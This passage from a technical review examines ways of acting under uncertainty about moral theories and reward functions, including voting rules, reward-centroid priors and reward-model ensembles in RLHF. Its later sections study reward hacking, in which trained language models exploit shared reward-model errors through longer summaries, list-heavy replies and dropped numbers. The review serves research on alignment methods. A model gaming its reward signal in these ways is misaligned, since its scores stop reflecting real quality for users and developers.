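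Their first alternative, Nash voting, represents each theory by a separate learning agent with a fixed budget of votes per episode. At every step, the agents vote for or against each action. Each agent's votes are weighted by the probability of its theory, and the action with the highest total wins.

In the classic dilemma, the stakes did not affect the outcome of Nash voting. Both sides spent their whole budget on the single decision, so the more probable theory won whether $X$ was 2 or 10. When an episode contained two dilemmas and the second $X$ was unknown, the voters saved some of their budget if the first dilemma was minor, so the stakes began to affect the outcome. In the double dilemma, Nash voting almost never chose the switch, the obvious compromise, because the stronger side could always impose its favourite. Voters trained against opponents whose preferences they didn't know in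 advance occasionally compromised.

Weighting votes rather than budgets by probability also prevents a theory from gaining votes when it is divided into variants with the same preferences. For example, if casting v votes uses v² of a theory's budget, and deontology and utilitarianism have budgets equal to their probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, deontology casts 0.63 votes and utilitarianism wins with 0.77. If deontology is divided into two variants with a probability of 0.2 each, they cast 0.89 votes together and deontology wins.

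Picking one theory at random at each decision also rules out compromises. If a theory with a probability of 0.1% favours a disaster, this method has about a 63% chance of causing it within 1,000 decisions.

### Variance voting

The second alternative is variance voting, which extends variance normalisation to sequences of decisions. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the return under reward function $i$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the agent's actual policy, and let $\mu_i(s)$ be its average over the $k$ actions. The agent chooses

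$$\arg\max_a \sum_i P(r_i)\,\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\frac1k\sum_a\big(Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)\big)^2\Big],$$

where the last expectation is over the states the agent encounters. If the $\sigma_i$ settle down, this is the same as planning for the mean after dividing each reward function by its $\sigma_i$. Variance voting therefore never chooses an action that every theory considers worse than another.

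Each theory's returns have to be calculated under the policy the agent will actually follow. Ecoffet and Lehman showed why with a dilemma in which the agent must lie to a guard before it can push the large man. When they calculated each theory's returns as if that theory would control every later action, the agent often lied and then didn't push, which was not the best course under either theory.

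Variance voting responded to the stakes in the classic dilemma and chose the switch in the double dilemma when the two probabilities were similar. A simplified version with one choice between two actions shows why it responds to the stakes. In training, $X$ was uniformly distributed between 1 and 10, which makes $\sigma$ about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. With equal probabilities, the agent flips the switch when $X$ is above 6.2. If utilitarianism has a probability of 0.8, the threshold falls to 2.3.

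The decision in one dilemma therefore depends on how serious the agent's other dilemmas are. If $X$ had ranged from 1 to 100, the threshold with equal probabilities would have been about 58, and the agent would have let the trolley hit ten people.

A related flaw is that adding the doomsday action, which neither theory would ever choose, often changed the agent's decision from flipping the switch to doing nothing. This action increases the spread of the utilitarian rewards much more than that of the deontological ones, so the utilitarian preference for the switch counts for less. In the simplified version with $X=10$, the probability of utilitarianism above which the agent flips the switch rises from about 0.37 to about 0.78. Minimax regret has the same flaw, as the swamp route showed.

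The agent could delete options that every theory rejects. But a third theory that ranked doomsday highly, even one with a tiny probability, would bring that option back into the calculation. The doomsday action did not affect Nash voting.

Ecoffet and Lehman expected a trade-off like this because of Arrow's theorem. It implies that any deterministic voting rule will either sometimes choose an option that everyone considers worse than another, sometimes let an irrelevant option change the result, or always follow one voter. The theorem is about rankings, but the economist Amartya Sen later extended it to numerical preferences without a common unit.

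Variance voting can also fail to settle on a policy. The $\sigma_i$ depend on which states the agent visits, and those states depend on the policy. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case in which choosing either of two actions changes the $\sigma_i$ so that the other action wins. A deterministic agent then switches between them forever, but a policy that takes each action half the time is stable.

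The experiments illustrate these flaws but give little evidence of how often they would arise in practice. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant once and, where training was unstable, presented the stage of the run they judged most representative.

They also described an approach that assumes a common scale exists but is hard to find. People could state values directly, or an agent could infer the scale from their choices under moral uncertainty. For the robot, two fixed points would be enough. If staying at home is worth 0 and the road is worth 5 whichever reward function is correct, then $r_2$ can't be doubled, because that would make the road worth 10.

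### Three ways to use the feasible set

An agent that infers rewards from behaviour may have infinitely many reward functions to combine. If an expert's policy is optimal under $r$, it is also optimal under $1000r$, so the feasible reward functions can be arbitrarily large, and averaging over them requires some limit on their scale.

Lazzati and Metelli address this in their work on reward centroids. An expert demonstrates a policy in one environment, and an agent then has to act in another, which may have different transitions or new constraints. They divide existing methods into three kinds. If $R(\pi,r)$ is the regret of policy $\pi$ in the new environment and $\mathcal F$ is the feasible set, the methods solve

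$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{best case:}&\quad \min_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal F}\ R(\pi,r),\\
\text{worst case:}&\quad \min_\pi\ \max_{r\in\mathcal F,\ |r|\le 1}\ R(\pi,r),\\
\text{on average:}&\quad \min_\pi\ \int_{\mathcal F} w(r)\,R(\pi,r)\,dr.
\end{aligned}
$$

A best-case method picks any reward function in the feasible set and plans for it, which works only if the choice happens to be a good one. Lazzati and Metelli classify Choi and Kim's MAP method as a best-case method.

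Worst-case methods need the bound $|r|\le1$ on every reward, because without it the largest regret can be infinite for every policy. The bound is arbitrary, and the problem is generally computationally hard. In the earlier paper that proposed this approach, Lazzati and Metelli gave an algorithm with guarantees for the narrower task of judging which of two policies is better.

On-average methods weight the reward functions by $w$. By the mean-reward theorem, it is enough to plan for the weighted average reward function. Lazzati and Metelli prefer these methods as a compromise between optimism and caution, but anyone using them still has to decide how to choose $w$.

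### Why a uniform prior favours some policies

A natural choice of prior is to treat each reward as equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Ramachandran and Amir proposed this kind of prior in 2007. With one reward for each state-action pair, the possible reward functions fill a cube. Lazzati and Metelli showed that the uniform prior over this cube makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others.

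Their example has two states with two actions each. In state 1, the agent can stay or move to state 2. In state 2, both actions keep the agent there. When the discount factor is close to 1, only the three rewards that the agent can collect forever matter: one for staying in state 1 and one for each action in state 2. Each is equally likely to be the highest, so staying in state 1 is optimal with probability 1/3 and moving is optimal with probability 2/3. The two policies that stay are optimal with probability 1/6 each, and the two that move with probability 1/3 each. So before seeing any demonstration, the agent thinks the expert is more likely to move to state 2, where there are more options.

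Whether this is a bias depends on what the agent should be neutral about. If rewards really are independent, a place with more options is more likely to contain the best one. A prior that is uniform over rewards is generally not uniform over policies, so choosing one kind of uniformity usually means giving up the other.

Requiring neutrality between policies can also be unreasonable. In another of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, rewards depend only on the state, and the agent can stay in either of two states or switch. Switching forever is optimal only if the two states have exactly equal rewards, which has probability zero under any smooth prior over the two rewards.

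### A replacement prior and its average

Lazzati and Metelli's replacement describes a reward function by the returns it leads to. Let $V(s)$ be the best return available from state $s$, and let $D(s,a)$ be the change in return from taking action $a$ first instead of the best action. $D$ is zero for the best action and negative or zero for the others. Every reward function then has the form

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s') + D(s,a).$$

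The new prior is uniform over reward functions for which $V$ and $D$ stay within fixed limits. For an optimal expert, the limit on $V$ also includes the factor $|\det(I-\gamma P_\pi)|^{-1/n}$, where $P_\pi$ is the transition matrix under the optimal policy $\pi$ and $n$ is the number of states. This factor cancels the formula's change in volume, so every deterministic policy is equally likely to be optimal.

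The limits on $V$ are symmetric around zero, so $V$ averages to zero over the feasible set and only $D$ remains. After rescaling, the averages for three common models of the expert are as follows, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $m$ is the number of actions.

| Model of the expert | Average reward of action $a$ in state $s$ |
|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | 1 if the expert takes $a$ in $s$, 0 if the expert takes another action, $1/m$ if the expert never visits $s$ |
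| Maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability | $\log \pi_E(a\mid s)$ |
| Chooses $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))$ | $\log \dfrac{\pi_E(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\pi_E(a'\mid s)}$ |

The two logarithmic formulas assume that the expert visits every state. For an expert who chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the second row gives rewards of −0.22 and −1.61, and the third gives 0 and −1.39. The second row gives even the expert's favourite action a negative reward where the expert was undecided, so an agent may take a detour to reach states where the expert was decisive. Fu, Luo and Levine considered the same reward in 2017 and found that it could cause errors in new environments.

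None of the three formulas depends on the limits on $V$ and $D$, provided that the limit on $D$ is large enough for the noisy experts, so the agent doesn't have to choose a scale. It also doesn't need to know the transitions of the expert's environment or sample reward functions. For an optimal expert, it only has to see each visited state once. If there are 20 such states and each appears in at least a tenth of the demonstrations, 60 demonstrations are enough to find the average reward exactly with 95% probability.

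### Replaying the expert's actions

Lazzati and Metelli tested the method on 10-by-10 grids. The agent could move in four directions or stay, and in the new environment every direction was reversed, so choosing "left" moved it right. They compared the resulting policy with one that matches the expert's occupancy measure as closely as possible in the new environment.

Both policies largely replayed the expert's actions, but the matching policy returned to the states the expert had visited most, while the average-reward policy treated all visited states alike. When an obstacle blocked the way and the discount factor was 0.9, the matching policy went around it and the average-reward policy stayed on the near side. With a discount factor of 0.99, both went around.

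A best-case method, which planned for a random member of the feasible set, behaved little like the expert. But the simulations had no true reward function, so they show that the new method imitates the expert more closely, not that it earns more reward.

One of the paper's theorems suggests that it could earn much less. If the expert visits every state, planning for the averages in the first and third rows of the table leads to the same action in each state as in the original environment, whatever the new transitions are. For example, in a corridor with a charger at the right-hand end, the expert presses "right" in every square and stays at the charger. If the new environment reverses the directions, the agent still presses "right", moves away from the charger and keeps pressing "right" at the left-hand wall. It earns the highest possible average reward because it always does what the expert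 did.

A person watching the demonstrations would conclude that the expert wanted to reach the charger. In the formula for $r(s,a)$, the value of being near the charger is part of $V$, which averages to zero. An agent that assumed rewards depend only on location would keep that information and could learn to press "left".

### What remains of the Bayesian justification

Lazzati and Metelli describe their prior as a mathematical tool and don't assume that the expert's reward function comes from it. The prior could hardly be a belief about what the expert likes, because it depends on the transitions and on the assumed model of the expert. For example, changing which way the doors open in a room would change the prior. An agent that saw the same expert in two different rooms would have two priors and no rule for choosing between them.

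The prior is also neutral only in the environment of the demonstrations. In another example, two policies are equally likely to be optimal there, but with one choice of limits their probabilities of being optimal are 1/3 and 2/3 in the new environment, where the agent has to act.

Neutrality between policies matters less than the argument for the new prior suggests. Once the agent knows the expert's whole policy, the prior probability of that policy cancels out of Bayes' rule. Lazzati and Metelli's own result for an optimal expert supports this, since weighting policies unequally changes the average reward only in states that the expert never visited. There, an action's reward becomes the weighted share of the remaining policies that take it. (The paper's formula uses the share that don't take it, which contradicts its own result for equal weights.) In visited states, the replaying comes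 from the assumption that $V$ is symmetric around zero, which neutrality between policies doesn't require.

The mean-reward theorem still applies, so the policy minimises average regret under the chosen weights. But this is a reason to follow the policy only if the weights represent what the agent believes or there is some other argument for them. Lazzati and Metelli justify the weights by arguing that the agent knows nothing more about the reward. They also prove that if the model of the expert is right and the environment hasn't changed, the policy is optimal under the true reward function. That guarantee comes from the feasible set and doesn't depend on believing the prior.

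A prior is easier to assess when a reason is given for it. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives each reward an independent bell-shaped prior centred on zero, on the grounds that this is generally safer than assuming incentives in states that nobody reaches. Whether it is safer depends on how zero compares with the other rewards. If every familiar step has a reward of −1, an unknown state with an expected reward of zero looks better than any familiar one.

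## Combining reward models when training language models, 2023 to 2026

When developers train language models on human feedback, they train several reward models on the same human comparisons and use the differences between them as a rough measure of uncertainty. They rarely write down a prior over reward functions. Each reply gets a score from each reward model, and the developers have to combine these scores into one.

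### Training against a reward model

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model $r(x,y)$, which scores reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and then train the language model to write replies with high scores. A penalty keeps the trained policy $\pi$ close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before this training:

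$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as $\pi$ favours replies that the reference policy rarely writes. In this section, $\beta$ is the weight of this penalty and no longer an expert's reliability. The best policy is

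$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The two routes in the shortcut example can stand for two replies that the reference policy picks equally often. B's mean reward is 0.6 higher than A's, so training on the mean multiplies the odds of B by $e^{0.6/\beta}$. The trained policy picks B 65% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 99.8% of the time at $\beta=0.1$.

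Developers can also skip the training and use best-of-$n$ selection, where the model writes $n$ replies and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Raising $n$ has much the same effect as lowering $\beta$.

With both methods, too much optimisation can make the true quality of the replies fall after an initial rise, even as the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation, or reward hacking when the policy exploits errors in the reward model.

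### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained $k$ reward models $r_1,\dots,r_k$ and compared three ways of combining their scores:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{mean:} &\quad \mu(x,y) = \tfrac1k\textstyle\sum_i r_i(x,y),\\
\text{minimum:} &\quad \min_i\ r_i(x,y),\\
\text{mean minus variance:} &\quad \mu(x,y) - c\,\tfrac1k\textstyle\sum_i \big(r_i(x,y)-\mu(x,y)\big)^2.
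\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose four of five reward models give B a score of 10, the fifth gives it −12, and all five give A a score of 5. The ensemble matches the robot's belief from the shortcut example, so using the mean selects B and using the minimum selects A. The third rule selects A when $c$ is above about 0.008.

The minimum rule applies maximin to each reply separately. Different reward models can give the lowest score for different replies, so the rule is as pessimistic as the Lavaland planner that used a new worst case at every step.

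Like other worst-case rules, the minimum depends on where each reward function has its zero. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that comparisons between replies to the same prompt do not determine the zero. To set it, they added a small term to each reward model's training objective, which pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

### The experiments of 2023

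Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled pairs of replies to about 46,000 prompts. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and scored the final replies with the gold model.

The mean, minimum and variance rules all improved the final gold score over that of a single reward model, in tests with reward models of 44 million parameters and best-of-$n$ selection from up to 12,500 replies. The gain was about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and variance rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean rule did when the labels were noisy.

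Coste and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that failed in the Minecraft experiments. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. With noisy labels, the variance between the five models grew about 2.5 times when the policy was trained on their mean, but only about 20% when it was trained with a variance penalty. This suggests that training on the mean led the policy towards replies that some of the models overrated.

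The gold model defines quality in these experiments, so a reply that it wrongly scores highly counts as a success. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human comparisons and studied how the reward models' errors were related. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on the comparisons, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

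The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they often gave different replies the highest score. Two models from different pretraining runs chose different replies from a set of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, but they also shared more errors, which is a disadvantage in an ensemble.

When summarising Reddit posts, summaries chosen using a single large reward model beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time, according to a still larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging those of five models from different runs raised it to 90%. The rule for combining scores mattered less than which models were combined. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum was generally worse than the other rules, although cautious rules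 did slightly better for the smaller models on this task.

Reward hacking persisted even with the most varied ensembles. Language models trained for helpfulness wrote about half of their replies as lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. Those trained for summary quality wrote summaries twice as long, and those trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries that left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these changes, and none of the three rules can correct an error that all the reward models share.

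### One formula for the three rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives a formula that includes all three rules as special cases. Let $p$ be the agent's belief about the reward of one reply. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with any distribution $Q$, but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The reply's cautious score is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

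$$\tilde r = \min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

To prove this, let $C=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$, which is the belief tilted towards low rewards. Taking logarithms gives $r=-\beta\log C-\beta\log\big(Q^*(r)/p(r)\big)$. Substituting this into the adversary's total gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) = -\beta\log C + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*).$$

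The last term is never negative and is zero only when $Q=Q^*$, so the lowest total is $-\beta\log C$.

When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can hardly afford to change the belief, and the formula gives the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, changing the belief costs almost nothing, and the formula gives the minimum. In between, one can expand it as

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots,$$

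where $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $\kappa_3$ measures how lopsided the belief is. Stopping after the second term gives the variance rule with $c = 1/(2\beta)$. This is exact for a normal belief, because all the later terms are zero.

The table applies the formula to B in the shortcut example. A always scores 5.

| $\beta$ | Adversary's probability of $r_2$ | Exact score of B | Score with only the first two terms |
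|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 1 | −10.4 | −33.1 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

B scores higher than A only when $\beta$ is above about 69. At $\beta=1$, the two-term version gives B a score of −33.1, although B is never worth less than −12. The paper notes this flaw but still recommends the two-term version for small ensembles, because a handful of models is too few to estimate the shape of the belief reliably. Even a variance estimated from five models has a typical error of about 71%.

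The weight on the adversary's changes and the weight on the policy's KL penalty are separate choices, so the formula doesn't determine how cautious an agent should be. The paper sets the two weights equal for simplicity.

### Why a correct belief still favours the mean

Cautious scoring seems to conflict with the mean-reward theorem. The KL penalty doesn't remove the conflict, because it doesn't depend on which reward function is correct:

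$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\bar r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The objective is still linear in the reward, so an agent with a correct belief should train on the mean. In the shortcut example with $\beta=10$, training on the mean produces a policy that takes B 51.5% of the time and has an expected return, minus the penalty, of 5.30. Training on the cautious scores produces a policy that takes B 38.8% of the time and gets 4.98. The untrained reference policy gets 5.3, so cautious training is worse than no training if the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 are right.

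The same paper uses a Bayesian argument to derive an optimistic formula, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. At $\beta=1$ the formula gives B a value of 9.8, almost as if $r_1$ were certain. This doesn't contradict the theorem either. The argument introduces an imaginary "success" event, whose probability grows exponentially with the reward, and infers which replies are likely given success, but an agent that wants the highest expected return has no reason to assume success.

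Caution therefore needs another justification, such as the developer's dislike of risk. A justification that matters more for reward hacking is that the developer's belief about the reward function is wrong for the replies that training makes more common.

### How training selects errors

Suppose a reward model's score for a reply is the true reward $r$ plus an error $e$. Under the formula for the best policy, the true reward multiplies the reply's odds by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and the error multiplies them by a further $\exp(e/\beta)$. A reply that the reward model overrates by 1 becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to correctly scored replies when $\beta=1$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta=0.1$. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved an exact formula for how much true reward a policy loses because of this exponential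 weighting of errors.

Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, and a reply can score high because it is good or because the reward model's error is positive. The largest errors tend to be on unusual replies, where the reward model had little data. As training continues, more of the replies are ones the reward model overrates, even if its errors average zero over the replies in the original data.

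For example, a program might pick the highest-scoring of 100 replies. Ninety are ordinary replies, each worth 1 and scored exactly 1. The other ten are strange replies worth 0, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. At least one strange reply scores above 1 about 82% of the time, so the program usually picks a worthless reply, even though the errors average zero.

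Averaging five reward models with independent errors reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.45, and the program then picks a strange reply only 12% of the time. If it also subtracts 1 from each strange reply's score because the models' scores for that reply differ, it almost never picks one. But if all five models make the same errors, their scores don't differ, and the program picks a strange reply 82% of the time under any of the three rules.

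A correct belief would avoid this problem. Someone who knew that strange replies were worthless would assign them a mean reward of 0, whatever their scores. If the replies' true rewards also varied around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the correct mean would be half the score, since a high score would be equally due to quality and to error. The average of an ensemble doesn't include this correction, so training on it differs from training on the mean reward under a correct belief, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will work. A penalty for disagreement partly replaces the missing correction, provided that the models disagree most where their errors are largest.

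Monteiro Paes and colleagues also proved that training on the average of $n$ independently drawn reward models approaches the result of training on the models' long-run average, and that the difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Adding more models does not remove a bias they all share, because the long-run average contains it too. These theorems assume that training finds the best policy for the combined score. The paper's experiments measured how close training methods come to the best possible score, and did not test ensembles.

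### Newer tests of cautious selection

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) uses a confidence interval instead of an ensemble. Its reward model is a weighted sum of features from a language model, and it estimates how reliably different kinds of people judge replies. Cautious best-of-$n$ selection picks the reply whose interval has the highest lower bound.

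If the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, the expected loss compared with always picking the best available reply provably shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The bound depends on how well the data cover the best replies, so poor coverage of bad replies does not weaken it.

In the experiment, a language model wrote 128 replies to each of 805 prompts, and a separate reward model scored the replies selected using the ordinary and cautious methods. The table shows the average score for each method.

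| Number of replies to choose from | Ordinary selection | Cautious selection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

Caution raised the score by 0.7% to 2.2%. Liu and colleagues also added it to three other versions of best-of-$n$ selection. Across all 20 cases, it helped in 17 and hurt in 3. But it didn't prevent overoptimisation. Increasing the number of replies from 40 to 128 lowered the score by about 50 points with or without caution. This is probably because the interval accounts only for error from the limited number of comparisons, not for inadequate features.

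*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) measures unfamiliarity more directly. A second network learns to predict the output of a fixed network built from the reward model's internal features, and its prediction error is the penalty for unfamiliar replies. The selection score weights the penalty by $\lambda$ and the reward by $1-\lambda$. In experiments, setting $\lambda$ to roughly 0.6 to 0.8 did better than using the reward or the penalty alone for most values of $n$. A comparison method that didn't use the reward model's features generally did no better than the reward alone, so the benefit depends on how one measures uncertainty.

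### Newer tests of cautious training

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, changed the KL penalty so that raising the probability of a reply costs more when its score is uncertain. If $\hat R$ is the estimated reward and $\sigma^2$ its variance, the best policy satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{\hat R(x,y)-\nu(x)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)} - 1,$$

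where $\nu(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. (The paper's formula leaves out $\nu$, which is valid only if every reply to a prompt has the same variance.) A high score can therefore do little to raise the probability of a reply whose score is very uncertain.

A related theorem covers a simpler penalty based on squared changes in probability. If the errors are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, weighting the penalty by variance never increases the chance that the trained policy is worse than the reference policy. The theorem doesn't guarantee a higher average reward.

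The experiments match this. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with the ordinary penalty and 80 with the new one for each of seven combinations of language model and reward model. For GPT-2 with an ensemble of ten reward models, the share of policies that did no better than the reference fell from 29% to 5%. The smallest fall, in two of the seven combinations, was from 29% to 24%. The average reward did not change significantly in any combination (0.31 against 0.34 for GPT-2).

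In six of the seven combinations, a large language model gave a range for each score. The experimenters drew the training reward at random from that range and defined the true reward as its midpoint, so the training reward was right on average. This left no average error for caution to correct, and caution made the results of training more consistent but not better on average. These six tests therefore can't show whether the method helps against the shared biases that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

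*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applied the minimum rule without training separate reward models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on human comparisons. It rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Every trained policy therefore implies a reward function, so an ensemble of policies implies an ensemble of reward functions.

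PEPO splits the comparisons into $L$ parts and trains one policy on each. It then weights each reply by the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it, after a correction that puts their implied rewards on a common zero. Leaving out the correction, suppose one policy gives three replies probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The lowest values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. After rescaling, the combined policy chooses the second reply half the time because both policies gave it a moderate probability, though neither ranked it first.

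The theorem for PEPO covers a finite table of prompts and replies. It guarantees that PEPO comes close to any policy whose replies the data cover well, even if the data cover other replies badly. The bound grows with the number of prompts and possible replies, so it is far too loose to give a useful guarantee for real language models. The theorem also requires many policies, 27 even with one prompt, ten possible replies and 95% confidence.

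The experiments used two or three policies and combined their probabilities one word fragment at a time, which approximates the method in the theorem. With ordinary DPO, the trained model's win rate against the starting model rose over the first few passes through the data and then fell, while with PEPO it rose and levelled off. PEPO's best win rates were 76.1% for a Llama model and 87.2% for a Mistral model, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two other cautious methods. For two of the models tested, adding more policies made the results worse because each policy learned from less data.

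### A claim that caution backfires

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that cautious training can make later reward hacking worse. They trained a model with DPO at three strengths of KL penalty, then continued training each version against an ensemble of three reward models. They measured hacking as the total amount by which the reward model's score exceeded accuracy on mathematics problems, with each taken relative to its starting value. The total was 31.1 for the weakest penalty, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the strongest.

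This is weak evidence against caution. Three results fall into a given order by chance one time in six, so the reported significance level below 0.05 can't be right. The measure also counts only the moments when the gap was positive, although it was negative for most of training. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a stronger penalty narrows the range of replies and makes the policy easier to mislead, but the three models had almost the same variety of replies before the second stage. The experiment also varied only how closely the model stayed to its reference policy. All three versions used the mean of the ensemble's scores, so the experiment didn't compare the mean with the minimum or a variance penalty.
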